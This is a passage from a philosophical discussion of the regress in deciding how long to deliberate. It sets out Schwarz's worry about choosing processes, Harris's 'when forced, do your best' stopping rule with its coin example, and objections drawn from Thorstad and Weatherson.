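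This is a strong reply to anyone who accepts ordinary expected utility theory but thinks the regress rules out any allowance for the cost of thinking. It is less convincing as an account of which procedures are rational. David opens the carton to look at the eggs, one of his friends also turns it over, and another opens it only if the underside is sticky. David thinks the less thorough method makes sense too. But two methods, like two cans, will rarely be exactly tied. If only the best solution to F(P) is rational, at most one of the three is shopping rationally, unless their circumstances differ. So Weatherson's argument about cans seems to apply equally to ways of choosing them.

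### Choosing between acting and thinking longer

Schwarz considers the suggestion that people choose a process, such as calculating or trusting their instincts, before they choose an act. This would explain why calculating is sometimes rational, because it might be better than the other processes. But people would also need a process for choosing processes, and Schwarz finds it absurd that they would make an infinite sequence of such choices. He asks why, if they can stop at one level, they can't stop at the level before.

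Someone at a fork in the road can go left, go right, or sit down and calculate, and all three are options in the same choice. Whichever they take will have a psychological explanation, such as habit or instinct, but the explanation need not include an earlier choice. Similarly, a process in David's brain led to his taking the can, as premise 2 requires, but it doesn't follow that he chose the process. Schwarz is not persuaded by the first suggestion, but he is not sure it is hopeless.

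Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, develops this into a rule for stopping. He is mainly concerned with uncertainty about which norms are correct, but his proposal also suits the question of how long to think. An agent is forced at every moment to choose between acting and deliberating further, because putting off acting is itself one of its options. Harris's rule is "when forced, do your best", which means taking whichever option looks best given what one has considered so far. If that option is more thought, the agent thinks for a while and then chooses again. If it is an act, the agent takes it without needing a separate decision to stop.

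Harris gives the example of someone on the way to an important presentation who sees a five-cent coin. Picking it up in two seconds would earn them the equivalent of $90 an hour, but it would also be a distraction. Harris doesn't know whether they should take the coin, but he is sure they shouldn't spend long thinking about it. Thinking can't gain them more than the difference between their best and worst options, which here is at most five cents. For David, the difference between the cans is worth a tenth of a second of his time. He doesn't know that figure, but he can see that the cans look alike and move on.

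Harris therefore rejects the view that people should reason through as many levels as they can, and the view that they should find a point where the higher levels agree. Either would be absurdly demanding for someone deciding whether to pick up a coin. His rule also needs no deadline, unlike Loui's.

Harris's rule relies on how things look to the agent, and Thorstad and Weatherson would point out that appearances can mislead. To many people, ten cents looks like the right price for the ball and further thought looks unnecessary. Harris could say they did their best, but Thorstad would still call their answer irrational. The rule is easier to follow than Thorstad's or Weatherson's standard, but following it is weaker evidence that someone has chosen well.

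The rule also does not guarantee that the agent will ever act. Harris expects the value of deliberating to decline until some ordinary act looks best. He says that someone who always prefers to go on thinking either is missing something obvious or has very unusual values. But thinking does not always become less valuable with each step. In the share-price problem, a second hint was worth nothing by itself but made a third one useful, so an agent might stop too soon. The immortal whose wine keeps improving will never open the bottle if he does what looks best each day.

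Harris also acknowledges that someone who does not accept his rule may start another regress by asking why they should follow it. He has no answer to that regress, but says his opponents have none either.
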